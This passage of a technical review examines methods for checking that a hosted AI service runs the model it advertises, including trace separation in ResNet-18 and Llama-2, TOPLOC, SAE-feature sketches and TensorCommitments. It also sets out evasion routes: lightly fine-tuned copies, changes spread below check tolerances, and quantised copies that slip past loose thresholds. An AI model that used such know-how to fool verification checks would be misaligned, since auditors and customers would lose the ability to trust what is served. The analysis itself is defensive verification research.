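ResNet-18 has 18 layers of weights. The first is a convolution, in which each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image. Sixteen more convolutions follow in four groups, each with two blocks of two convolutions. The final layer, the classifier, scores the categories. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) describes how the network adds each block's input to the result of its convolutions, then sets negative sums to zero. A local check at the end of a block therefore needs the block's input as well as the inputs to its last convolution.

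In the first experiment, $M$ distinguished dogs from cats with 95% accuracy, and $M'$ distinguished dogs from squirrels with 98% accuracy. The team ran both models on 3,522 pictures of dogs and drew 50 random paths for each picture, or 176,100 in total. The lowest average separation along any path was 0.070.

The second experiment used two dog-and-cat classifiers, trained on the same cat pictures but each on a different set of 1,500 dog pictures. On 2,509 validation images, the lowest path average was 0.081 and the mean was 0.302.

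For the third, the team chose categories that look more alike. $M$ distinguished between two dog breeds, the Entlebucher and the Scottish Deerhound, and $M'$ between the Bernese Mountain Dog and the Scottish Deerhound. With 26 images and 250 paths for each, the lowest average was 0.089 and the mean was 0.240.

No path in any experiment had an average of zero, but the average doesn't show how much the layers differ. If it covers all 18 layers, an average of 0.070 would be the same whether every layer had a value of 0.070 or one layer had 1.26 and the other 17 had zero. The first layer always contributes zero, because both terms of the formula apply $M$'s weights to the same image.

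It is also unclear how closely the path measurements resemble a real check. Anchuri and colleagues say they substituted activations from $M'$ into $M$ along each path and recomputed the formula. If they replaced only the neurons on the path, each recomputed neuron had just one changed input, whereas in a local check all the inputs come from the submitted trace.

The number of paths also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 176,100 paths in the first experiment come from a single pair of models, and there are only three pairs altogether. Even if 60% of possible pairs had no separation, three pairs drawn at random would all show separation about 6% of the time ($0.4^3$).

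### Differences by layer

To see where in the network the models differed, the team compared the distributions of their activations. Let $P$ be the distribution in one layer of $M$ and $Q$ the distribution in the same layer of $M'$, and let $R = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ be an equal mixture of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average KL divergence from the mixture:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

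The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical. If they don't overlap at all, it is 1 with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms. For example, if 20% of the activations are above zero in one model and 80% in the other, and we record only whether each one is above zero, the divergence is about 0.278 in base 2.

| Experiment | First convolution | Last convolution of the third group | Classifier |
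|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/cat and dog/squirrel | 0.0 | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| Dog/cat with different dog pictures | 0.0 | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| Dog breeds | 0.0 | 0.287 | 0.719 |

The 0.719 is above the maximum for natural logarithms, so the team must have used another base or reported a related quantity, such as the square root of the divergence, which some common software returns. If these figures are square roots, the 0.285 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.08.

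Anchuri and colleagues attribute the zeros at the first convolution to the two models having learned similar low-level features. That may be right, but the zeros are automatic if they computed these activations as in the separation value, with $M$'s weights for both models. The zeros could then occur even if the first layer's weights had changed greatly, and a local check at that layer could detect such a change.

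In the first experiment, the divergence was 0.198 at the end of the first group, fell to 0.093 at the last convolution, and rose again at the classifier, so the differences do not simply grow with depth.

The divergence also ignores which neuron produced which activation, so reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change it. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that the traces match, although a high one shows that the activations differ somewhere. The team's proposed procedure for measuring trace distance leaves out every layer with a divergence of 0.05 or less, so it would exclude the first convolution and could exclude other layers whose neurons differ a great deal.

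### Same answers from different traces

Trace separation is a claim about queries on which the two models' outputs are far apart. The test images come from categories that both models can recognize, so the models mostly agree. If the accuracies of 95% and 98% hold for dogs, both models labeled at least 93% of the 3,522 pictures "dog". The team describes the pictures as "positive instances in both models", which may mean that it kept only those that both models classified correctly.

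The experiments show that models trained differently produce different activations, even when they give the same answers. This finding neither implies nor follows from the claim that different outputs imply different traces.

It could still be useful to a verifier. The second experiment resembles the unlicensed-data scenario, in which the two models may agree on most queries and other-model soundness would rarely apply. Local checks might fail anyway, but finding out would require counting the rejected paths.

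The two dog-and-cat classifiers would also suit the more direct test suggested earlier, which compares queries where two models disagree with queries where they agree. If each classifier were wrong on 5% of the 2,509 validation images, and they were never wrong on the same image, they would disagree on about 250 images.

*Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) makes this kind of comparison between ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family, and a fine-tuned copy of it. The comparison used one set of low-contrast images that both models classified correctly and another set that only the fine-tuned copy classified correctly. In each layer, the two models' activations were about equally correlated for both sets, so the internal differences were no larger for the images on which the models' answers differed.

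This is consistent with trace separation. If fine-tuning pushes the traces far apart on every image, they are also far apart on the images where the outputs differ, so the condition holds. But then the separation comes from the fine-tuning, and the difference in outputs adds little to it. With lighter fine-tuning, the traces might be close on every image, including those where the outputs differ.

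*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) assumes a link between activations and outputs, so it can't test trace separation. The benchmark compares similarity measures on sets of ten trained networks, including ResNet-18s, that differ only in their *seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. It scores each measure by how closely the similarity of two networks' last hidden layers tracks the similarity of their predictions, and it treats a low score as a weakness in the measure rather than as evidence against the link.

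### A shared starting point

Both models in each experiment appear to have started from the same pre-trained ResNet-18, which the team then fine-tuned on its own pictures. This makes the experiments more informative in one respect, because the neurons stay in the same order and a difference between the traces therefore reflects a change that fine-tuning made.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for matching groups of neurons in deep networks trained from different seeds and found almost none. Such networks can still hold much the same information. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), researchers have closely matched the inner layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds by inserting a single linear layer with a bias term.

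How much fine-tuning changes each layer is a question that Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied with ResNet-50. They trained pairs of models on chest X-rays and compared them with CKA, the similarity score described earlier, for which 1 means the same pattern of resemblances between images:

| Pair of models | First convolution | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
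|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Both trained from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned pair was similar in the early layers and increasingly different in later ones. The pattern was less regular on clip art, where the scores were 0.43, 0.19, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.12.

The near-zero scores in the second row are hard to reconcile with other work. Kornblith and colleagues used the same measure to compare ten 10-layer networks trained from different random weights. For 99.3% of layers, the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one, which would be surprising if the scores were close to zero. The contrast between the two rows is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

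Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' weights, which is more relevant to a local check than any comparison of activations. For clip art, the distance was 178 between two models fine-tuned from the same weights and 822 between two trained from random weights. Individual parts of the network showed the same trend. Distances were larger in later layers, although those layers also have more weights. These results suggest that fine-tuning a whole network causes at least small mismatches in every layer, and a random path checks a neuron in every layer. This is some of the best indirect evidence that the test would work on fine-tuned substitutes, if the mismatches are larger than rounding error.

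A provider could fine-tune only the classifier, which is common and takes less compute than fine-tuning the whole model. Every separation value would then be zero, as in the example with the changed output layer. The non-zero values show that the team's models also differed in earlier layers, so the experiments don't cover this kind of substitute. The random-path test could still detect it, because every path begins with a check on an output neuron.

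### Models that differ only in their seed

Anchuri and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that separation captures "dataset-level variations". To support this, they would need a control pair of models trained on the same pictures with different seeds. Without one, the separation could come from randomness in training.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small convolutional network (not a ResNet) that differed only in their seed. All ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. In each layer, the team measured how far apart each network placed every pair of 1,000 test images, then calculated how much of the variation in these distances two copies shared. The copies were very similar in the first layer, but the shared variation fell to 44% in later ones. It fell by a comparable amount when the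 team trained networks on completely separate pictures of the same categories, so a new seed changed the internal activations about as much as a new set of pictures did.

The cause of the separation doesn't matter to a verifier who only wants to know whether the provider ran $M$. But someone trying to prove that a provider used forbidden data couldn't rely on separation, because retraining on the licensed data with a new seed might produce just as much separation.

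Mehrer and colleagues also found that the copies arranged the categories in mostly the same way relative to one another. When they compared only the average position of each category, the copies shared 88% of the variation in the last layer. The copies differed mainly in how they arranged individual images within a category, which classification training does little to control. The test images for each pair of ResNet-18s came from categories the models shared, so much of the difference between their traces may have no effect on the answer.

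Independent studies of ResNet-18 agree with Anchuri and colleagues that early layers differ least. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared models trained to estimate different spatial properties of objects. In early to middle layers, most pairs trained on different tasks were nearly as similar as pairs trained on the same task with different seeds. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (2020) compared ResNet-18s trained on three datasets, two of everyday photographs and one of house numbers, and found high similarity up to the last of the eight blocks.

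The studies disagree about the later layers. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* places the main difference in the last block, but in the dog experiment the Jensen–Shannon divergence was lower there than anywhere except the first convolution. The different measures may explain this, since two layers can have similar distributions of activations but arrange the images quite differently. The location of the main difference also varies with the network's design. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, Mehrer and colleagues found the least agreement in the first fully connected layer, near the end of the network (62%), and more in the last hidden layer (84%).

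The size of the difference also depends on how much training data the models had. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived a formula for a simple case, in which two linear networks learn the same task from separate, noisy datasets. If $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

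$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With equal signal and noise, the correlation is 0.09 for $\alpha = 1.1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha = 11$. In experiments with more realistic networks and data, Umar and Laio found the same pattern, with the least similarity when a network had barely enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. Separation between two-category classifiers trained on 1,500 dog pictures each may therefore be much larger or smaller than separation between models trained on millions of examples.

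## Evidence from Llama and other language models

A provider of hosted AI is more likely to swap out a language model than an image classifier that tells dogs from cats. Anchuri and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in two versions in 2023. The *base* model continues whatever text it receives. The *chat* version is the same model after further training to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. They used the chat version as the advertised model $M$ and the base model as the substitute $M'$.

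The pair resembles a provider serving a model without safety training rather than one trying to save money, because both versions have the same number of weights and cost the same to run.

### How much the weights differ

Llama-2-7B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 activations and passes it through 32 *blocks*. Each block applies attention and a feed-forward network, and adds the results to the vector. The model's weights are stored in 291 arrays. Each block has nine of them, seven matrices and two lists of scaling factors for the normalisation layers, and the remaining three are outside the blocks.

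For each array, the team measured the size of the difference between the two models relative to the size of the weights:

$$\frac{\lVert W_M - W_{M'}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_M\rVert_F}$$

The mean difference over all 291 arrays was 0.052, but the normalisation layers, at 0.010, lower this figure. The matrices inside the blocks, which account for most of the arithmetic, differed by 0.063 to 0.066 on average, and the output layer differed by 0.124.

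The team reports these figures to show how similar the models are. They are also the best available clue to whether local checks would catch the base model, because a check fails when the *weights* in a layer differ. Suppose the provider submits the base model's real trace, and the activations entering some layer are $a$. Before the fixed function $\phi$, the mismatches in that layer are

$$(W_M - W_{M'})\,a$$

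If the changes in the weights are unrelated to $a$, the typical mismatch is about 6.5% of the layer's typical sum. Storing a number in the 16-bit format the team used changes it by at most about 0.05%, although errors build up over a long sum. Suppose the verifier accepts mismatches of up to 1% of the typical sum. If the mismatches follow a bell curve, about 12% of neurons would pass, and the chance of ten independent checks all passing would be about one in a billion. A path through 32 blocks involves far more than ten checks, so the verifier would almost certainly detect the base model.

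That is a rough estimate from averages. Anchuri and colleagues ran both models and could have counted how many paths the test rejected, but they report separation values instead.

### Why later blocks differ more

The team ran 25 token sequences through both models and computed separation values at 290 points in the network, probably one for every weight array except the table that turns tokens into vectors. The averages rose with depth:

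| Block | Mean separation value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the lowest) | 0.013 |
| 1–8 | up to 0.092 |
| 9–24 | about 0.096 to 0.123 |
| 25 | 0.130 |
| 30 | 0.181 |
| 31 | 0.267 |

The median was about 0.105. According to Anchuri and colleagues, the rise occurs because early blocks extract basic features, which differ little between the models, while later blocks process more complex ones.

This seems to be at most part of the explanation. The relative weight differences in the ordinary neuron layers varied by only ±0.003, so the chat training seems to have changed early and late blocks by about the same proportion. But the separation value depends on how a layer's inputs differ. Block 0 receives almost the same vector in both models, while block 31 receives a vector with contributions from 31 earlier blocks, each slightly different in the two models. If 32 blocks each added a difference of 0.013 in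 unrelated directions, the total would be $0.013 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 0.07$. If they all added it in the same direction, the total would be 0.42. The measured value of 0.267 lies between the two.

Accumulation doesn't explain the uneven pace, though. The separation value grew about sevenfold over the first nine blocks, hardly changed over the next sixteen, and then more than doubled in the last seven. The last blocks turn the vector into a prediction of the next token, and chat training mainly changes those predictions, which may account for the final jump. Larger activations may also contribute. A difference of 0.267 between activations of about 10 would be proportionally smaller than a difference of 0.013 between activations of about 0.1, and the team doesn't report how large the activations were in each block.

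The trend matters less for the random-path test than it appears to. If the weights changed by similar proportions throughout, local checks should fail about as often in early blocks as in late ones. A single random check might therefore detect this particular substitute nearly as well as a path.

### From one path to the whole trace

The team considered the full traces of the two language models too large to compare. They argued that comparing paths is enough, because if one path differs, then "necessarily the traces are different".

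This is correct as a statement about equality, but one differing path doesn't show that the traces are far apart whenever the outputs are, which trace separation requires. It also doesn't show that a good share of paths fail a local check, which is necessary for the random-path test to work.

The experiment also can't show how often separation fails. Anchuri and colleagues didn't report how far apart the two models' outputs were on the 25 sequences, so readers can't tell which sequences count toward the failure rate. Even if all 25 had distant outputs and distant traces, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 queries without a failure. Their procedure for choosing thresholds looks for a trace distance that 99% of the relevant queries exceed, and with 25 queries that is the smallest distance in the sample.

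They do report one check on the choice of path. They picked the neuron with the smallest separation value in each layer instead of a random one, and say that this "yields consistent results". They give no figures, and the claim is hard to interpret. If the separation values in a layer of 4,096 neurons come from a bell curve and average 0.105, the smallest should be around 0.00004, which is almost no separation, so a path of such neurons should look very different from a random one.

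All of this evidence concerns one pair of models from 2023. The team did not test smaller, *pruned* (with some weights removed) or quantised models, although a provider trying to cut costs would probably choose one of these.

### Fingerprints of the final activations

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, comes closer to comparing traces directly. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider submit a compact record of the largest activations in the last hidden layer:

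1. For every 32 tokens it generates, the provider finds the 128 largest of the roughly 131,000 activations in that layer.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points. For Llama-3.1-8B the record takes up 258 bytes, while the activations themselves would take 262 kB.
3. The verifier runs $M$ on the same prompt and reply and finds its own largest activations.
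4. It compares them with the values on the provider's curve, and rejects the reply if the errors exceed fixed thresholds.

The verifier therefore has to run the model, which the random-path test doesn't require. The text already exists, so the verifier can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The verifier still needs a powerful graphics card.

TOPLOC can probably detect a model with only its first block fine-tuned, which most local checks would miss. But it can't detect a change confined to the output layer, where every random path begins, because such a change leaves the final hidden activations the same for any given text.

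The preprint of *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a test with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Intellect-1 and Gemma-2-9B. The team generated replies with each model and checked them against all four. All errors stayed below the thresholds when replies were checked against the model that generated them, and exceeded them in all 12 combinations of different models.

This is a clean result on newer models than Llama-2, and it is reported as counts of accepted and rejected replies instead of an average difference. But the substitutes were easy to tell apart because none of the four models is a fine-tuned copy of another, so a neuron's position in one has no particular meaning in another. If the positions of the 128 largest activations were unrelated, two models would share an average of $128^2/131{,}072 \approx 0.13$ positions. A chat model and its base version would have been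 a harder test.

### Traces made of features

A third approach converts the activations into *features* before comparing them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to describe one layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to study what a model computes, because single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, uses the features as a fingerprint of the model.

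For each token, the provider takes the activations at one published layer, runs them through a public autoencoder, and keeps the 32 strongest features with their values. This list is the token's *sketch*. The provider commits to the sketches for all tokens before the verifier picks which ones to open.

The verifier compares an opened sketch with a public library of 96 short prompts, called *probes*, which cover tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each probe $i$, the library lists the 32 features that are strongest when $M$ runs on it. Each feature $j$ has a reference value $\mu_{ij}$ and a noise level $\sigma_{ij}$, measured by running $M$ with different number formats and software. If the sketch gives feature $j$ the value $f_j$, or zero when the feature is missing, the score is

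$$z_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j} \frac{|f_j - \mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

Suppose a feature has a reference value of 5.0 and a noise level of 0.1. A committed value of 5.1 contributes 1 to the sum, and a missing feature contributes 50. The verifier averages $z_i$ over the probes and rejects the provider if the average is above a threshold.

Liu set the threshold at the highest score in a set of honest runs. For Qwen3-1.7B this was 1.509, from 112 runs. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B it was 1.09, from 64 runs each. Liu had earlier used 1.13 for Qwen3, based on 64 runs whose highest score was 1.12. But 24 of 48 new honest runs with different random seeds scored above 1.13 and would have led to false accusations. No run exceeds 1.509 because Liu chose the maximum as the threshold, but runs with other seeds might.

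All 17 substitutes that Liu counts in the main results failed the test. The paper's complete table has 33 entries, including variants and repeated runs, and the test rejected all of those as well. The lowest scores are the most informative:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Score | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B, trained to imitate $M$'s activations | 4.19 | 2.8 |
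| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B-it, trained the same way | 105.9 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B-it, trained the same way | 43.7 | 40 |

Gemma-2-2B-it is the version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. Liu did the imitation training with *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing and leaves the original weights unchanged while training a small addition to each matrix. Training Qwen3-0.6B this way took 24 minutes and about 32 cents of computing. It also made Qwen3-0.6B noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and both trained Gemma models became practically useless as language models.

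Without that training, substitutes from other model families scored 52 to 81 against Qwen3-1.7B. A smaller model's activations don't fit an autoencoder made for $M$, so Liu first converted them with a linear map. In the Qwen3 library, a sketch that contained none of the expected features would score 57.38, and one version of Qwen3-0.6B, with a map but no further training, scored exactly that. The high scores may therefore mean only that the map failed to produce recognisable features, so they are weak evidence of how differently the substitutes compute.

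The experiment most similar to the Llama-2 one substitutes Gemma-2-2B-it for Gemma-2-2B. Liu calls this pair "the closest call" among eight Gemma substitutes. On an older version of the score, the substitute was at 2.3 times the threshold, and the test rejected it in every run. However, the range Liu gives for the eight starts at 1.9, so another substitute may have come closer. Although the two models have the same layout, Liu seems to have used a linear map here too, so some of the gap may come from the map rather than the fine-tuning.

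The results are also unlikely to apply to ordinary queries. Liu calculates that no choice of 32 features could score below 44.24 against all 96 Qwen3 probes together, because different probes activate mostly different features. This limit applies to honest and forged sketches alike. Honest scores were at most 1.509, which is possible only if each probe prompt was compared with its own library entry. The experiments therefore show that models differ on 96 known prompts. A customer's own question would activate other features, so $M$ itself would probably fail.

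Committing to the sketches took little extra time, adding 2.1% to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests together and 18.5% when it handled one. But the motivating example is a 7-billion-weight model sold as a 70-billion-weight one, and Liu tested no advertised model with more than nine billion weights. The table also doesn't clearly support Liu's claim that detection margins grow with the size of the autoencoder, since the multiple for trained substitutes fell from 97 to 40 when Liu moved to a larger Gemma model and an autoencoder eight times as wide.

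### Detection rates for altered models

Unlike the Llama-2 experiment, *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its test catches tampering. The provider commits to each block's output activations. The verifier then recomputes a few of them from $M$'s weights, much as in a local check, and accepts small rounding errors. The random-path test visits every layer, whereas this one concentrates on the layers where tampering is most likely to affect the output. It estimates which layers these are from statistical patterns in the weights.

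Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier selects a given layer, $\rho$ the fraction of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and $k$ the number of entries it samples there. The chance of detection is at least

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\rho)^k\big)$$

apart from a negligible chance that the provider breaks the commitment. With $p = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is about 44%. The fraction $\rho$ is what a verifier most needs to know about any substitute, and neither the separation values for Llama-2 nor Liu's scores provide it.

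On Llama-2-13B, the scheme detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. On three newer models with 9 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, it detected 94.9% to 96.3%. The paper's threat model includes a provider that runs a cheaper model, but the attacks in its main comparison are random noise in the computation, changes to the customer's prompt, and the attacks from TOPLOC's evaluation.

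Adding noise to the weights is somewhat relevant to substitution, because a noisy copy of $M$ is another model with the same layout, and a provider that runs it can submit the copy's real trace. In the experiment on which layers to check, Baser and colleagues altered half of each model's layers and made sure that the output token changed, which is close to the situation other-model soundness describes. But random noise disturbs a layer in every direction, whereas fine-tuning changes it in particular directions, so the detection rates may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

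Baser and colleagues attribute TOPLOC's misses to changes that preserve the final activations, such as small edits to the weights. These misses are often harmless, because if the final hidden activations and the output weights are unchanged, the logits are too, and the customer gets the right prediction. A miss matters when a slight change in the activations is enough to switch the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

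### Lightly fine-tuned copies

The hardest substitutes to detect may be copies of $M$ with very little extra training. Removing a model's safety training can take as few as 100 examples, while the chat training that separates the two Llama-2 models was far more extensive. Simple algebra gives a rough idea of what to expect from a lighter change.

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical setting trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But once the provider merges this product into the model, the merge can change every weight in the matrix. A fine-tune with few trained numbers can therefore cause mismatches at every neuron in a layer, and one random path may be enough to find a mismatch.

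The size of the mismatches is a bigger problem. In the simplest case, the addition is the product of one column $b$ and one row $u^\top$. The mismatch at neuron $j$, before the fixed function, is then

$$b_j\,(u \cdot a)$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the layer. It depends on how closely $a$ lines up with $u$. Suppose the addition is 0.1% of the size of the original weights, compared with 6.5% for the Llama-2 pair:

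- If $a$ is at right angles to $u$, there is no mismatch anywhere in the layer.
- If $a$ points in an unrelated direction, the typical mismatch is about 0.1% of the layer's typical sum, and a verifier with a 1% tolerance would accept nearly all of it.
- If $a$ points exactly along $u$, the mismatch is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ times larger, or 6.4%, and most neurons fail.

This favours the verifier when fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour only on certain queries. Those are the queries on which $a$ aligns with $u$, so the mismatches are largest where the answers change. But this depends on the change being concentrated. A provider could also alter the output through small changes in many layers, each below the tolerance. The traces might then be well separated by the end of the network, but every local check would pass.

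Neither the Llama-2 experiment nor TOPLOC's test of four models includes a lightly fine-tuned copy. A researcher could test such copies by fine-tuning $M$ on progressively fewer examples and counting the rejected paths at each stage, separately for queries where the output changed and queries where it didn't.

The table lists the smallest gap in each experiment. The gaps are on different scales, so they can't be compared with one another.

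| Source | Advertised model and substitute | Quantity compared | Sample size | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat; base | Separation value | 25 sequences, 290 points each | Block average of 0.013 |
| Ong and colleagues | Four unrelated or differently sized models | Largest activations in the last hidden layer | 12 combinations of models | Above the thresholds in all 12 |
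| Liu | Qwen3-1.7B; Qwen3-0.6B trained to imitate it | Features at layer 14 | 96 probes | 2.8 times the threshold |
| Liu | Gemma-2-2B; Gemma-2-2B-it | Features at layer 12 | 96 probes | 2.3 times the threshold (older score) |
| Liu | Gemma-2-9B; Gemma-2-2B-it trained to imitate it | Features at layer 20 | 96 probes | 40 times the threshold |
| Baser and colleagues | Llama-2-13B; the same model under attack | Recomputed activations | 100 attacks, 10 seeds each | No gap given; 96.02% detected |

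## Separating a substituted model from numerical noise

The earlier estimate that local checks would catch the Llama-2 base model assumed that the verifier accepts mismatches of up to 1% as rounding error, but no measurement supports that figure. If real rounding errors are often larger, the test will flag honest providers. If they are much smaller, a 1% tolerance could let through close copies of $M$ that a tighter one would catch.

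### Why honest traces differ

Neural networks mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

- (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times.
- 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

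Real floating-point formats keep more digits or use binary digits, but an activation in Llama-2-7B is typically a sum of at least 4,096 products. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders gives 102 different totals.

The order depends on the hardware, on the *kernels* (the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics card), and on how busy the service is. A server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial totals. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums. A customer's activations therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

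To show the effect on text, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company also wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical. The kernels are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with Qwen3-8B.

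With deterministic kernels like these, a provider could delete a trace and recompute it exactly when the verifier asks for it. Two honest servers would no longer disagree in the last digit, so the verifier could insist on exact equality. But this works only if everyone uses the same hardware and software, because a different card or software version may add numbers in a different order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, expect that verifiers will still have to tolerate some variation, since real services use several types of card and custom kernels. Exact equality is also harder to achieve in the random-path test, because its verifier recomputes single neurons, perhaps on an ordinary processor, and would have to copy the exact order in which the provider's card added the products.

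### How much mismatch to accept

The random-path test, as Anchuri and colleagues define it, accepts a trace only if every recomputed activation exactly equals the claimed one. They acknowledge that very strict thresholds could reject honest providers, and suggest a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. This tolerance comes from experiments on a network of about 100 neurons that identifies species of iris.

The suggested tolerance would be too strict for a large language model. In the 16-bit format the team used for Llama-2-7B, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, they are about 0.008 apart. If the provider and the verifier round the same activation to different neighbours, the mismatch is 10 to 80 times the tolerance.

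The tolerance also has to allow for the number of checks on a path. If one honest check in 10,000 exceeds it, an honest provider fails a path of 192 checks (one for each table in the Llama-2-7B benchmark) 1.9% of the time. To keep false alarms below one path in 1,200, the rate used earlier for repeated audits, the tolerance must be loose enough that an honest check exceeds it only about once in 230,000 times.

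A loose tolerance lets quantised copies pass. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. If these are evenly spaced and the weights follow a bell curve, rounding changes a weight by roughly 9% of its typical size, and the mismatches in local checks are about 9% of a layer's typical sum. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the mismatches shrink to about 0.5%. A path of 192 independent checks would then catch the 4-bit copy at any tolerance up to 2%. The outcome for the 8-bit copy depends heavily on the exact figure:

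| Tolerance, as a share of the typical sum | Chance that a path accepts the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5% | 60% |
| 2% | 99% |

A suitable tolerance can be measured. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran four models, including ResNet-152 and Qwen3-8B, on four types of graphics card and recorded how much the results of each operation varied. For language models and similar networks, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case that the floating-point standard allows. This is partly because the worst case assumes that every rounding error in a sum goes in the same direction. Errors in random directions partly cancel, which makes the total about 64 times smaller in a sum of 4,096 terms.

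In tests by Yao's team, tolerances based on the observed differences produced no false alarms. These tolerances also suit local checks well, because each check covers a single operation with known inputs, so errors from earlier layers don't build up. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and a service that runs in 16 bits will have larger rounding errors.

### Thresholds without an honest baseline

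Anchuri and colleagues report no honest runs of $M$ on different hardware in the ResNet-18 and Llama-2 experiments. They write that all the Llama-2 separation values were above 0.01 and therefore "clearly distinguishable", but don't explain why 0.01 is the right cut-off. In the format they used, adjacent representable numbers near 10 are about 0.008 apart. The lowest block average, 0.013, would be less than two rounding steps if that block's activations were about 10, but a substantial difference if they were about 0.1. Running the chat model on a second type of card and computing the same values would have shown how much of the separation was noise.

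Their procedure for choosing thresholds, for which they report no results, has the same gap. For one advertised model and one substitute, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on many queries and record the logits and traces.
2. Keep only the layers in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' activations is above 0.05.
3. For each query, compute an *output gap* (the Euclidean distance between the logits) and a *trace gap* (the average absolute difference between activations in the remaining layers).
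4. For each possible output threshold, take all the queries with at least that output gap, and find the trace gap that 99% of them exceed. Keep the pair of thresholds if this trace gap is above a noise floor of $10^{-4}$.
5. Starting with the smallest output threshold, run the random-path test 50 times on every substitute trace whose trace gap is above the paired threshold. Choose the first pair for which the test wrongly accepts at most 5% of the time.
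6. Repeat for 5 to 10 substitutes and keep the smallest thresholds.

For example, suppose 200 queries have logits at least 1 apart, and the trace gap is above 0.03 for 198 of them. The pair (1, 0.03) passes step 4. If the random-path test accepts 3% of the time on traces more than 0.03 apart, the procedure can choose this pair. The 1% in step 4 is used as the separation error $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$, and the 3% is an estimate of the test error $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$.

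The test in step 5 still requires exact equality, so $M$ running on another card would fail it. Almost any substitute would fail too, which would put the estimated miss rate close to zero, but no step measures how often the test rejects $M$ itself. The fixed noise floor doesn't prevent these false rejections, because it applies to the trace gap between the two models, not to the mismatch in a local check.

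Step 6 also treats the output threshold incorrectly. Suppose the procedure chooses an output threshold of 1 for one substitute and 3 for another. If the verifier kept the smaller number, it would claim to detect the second substitute at output gaps where the procedure had found no acceptable pair. The verifier should keep the largest output threshold and the smallest trace threshold.

### Noise measured across honest set-ups

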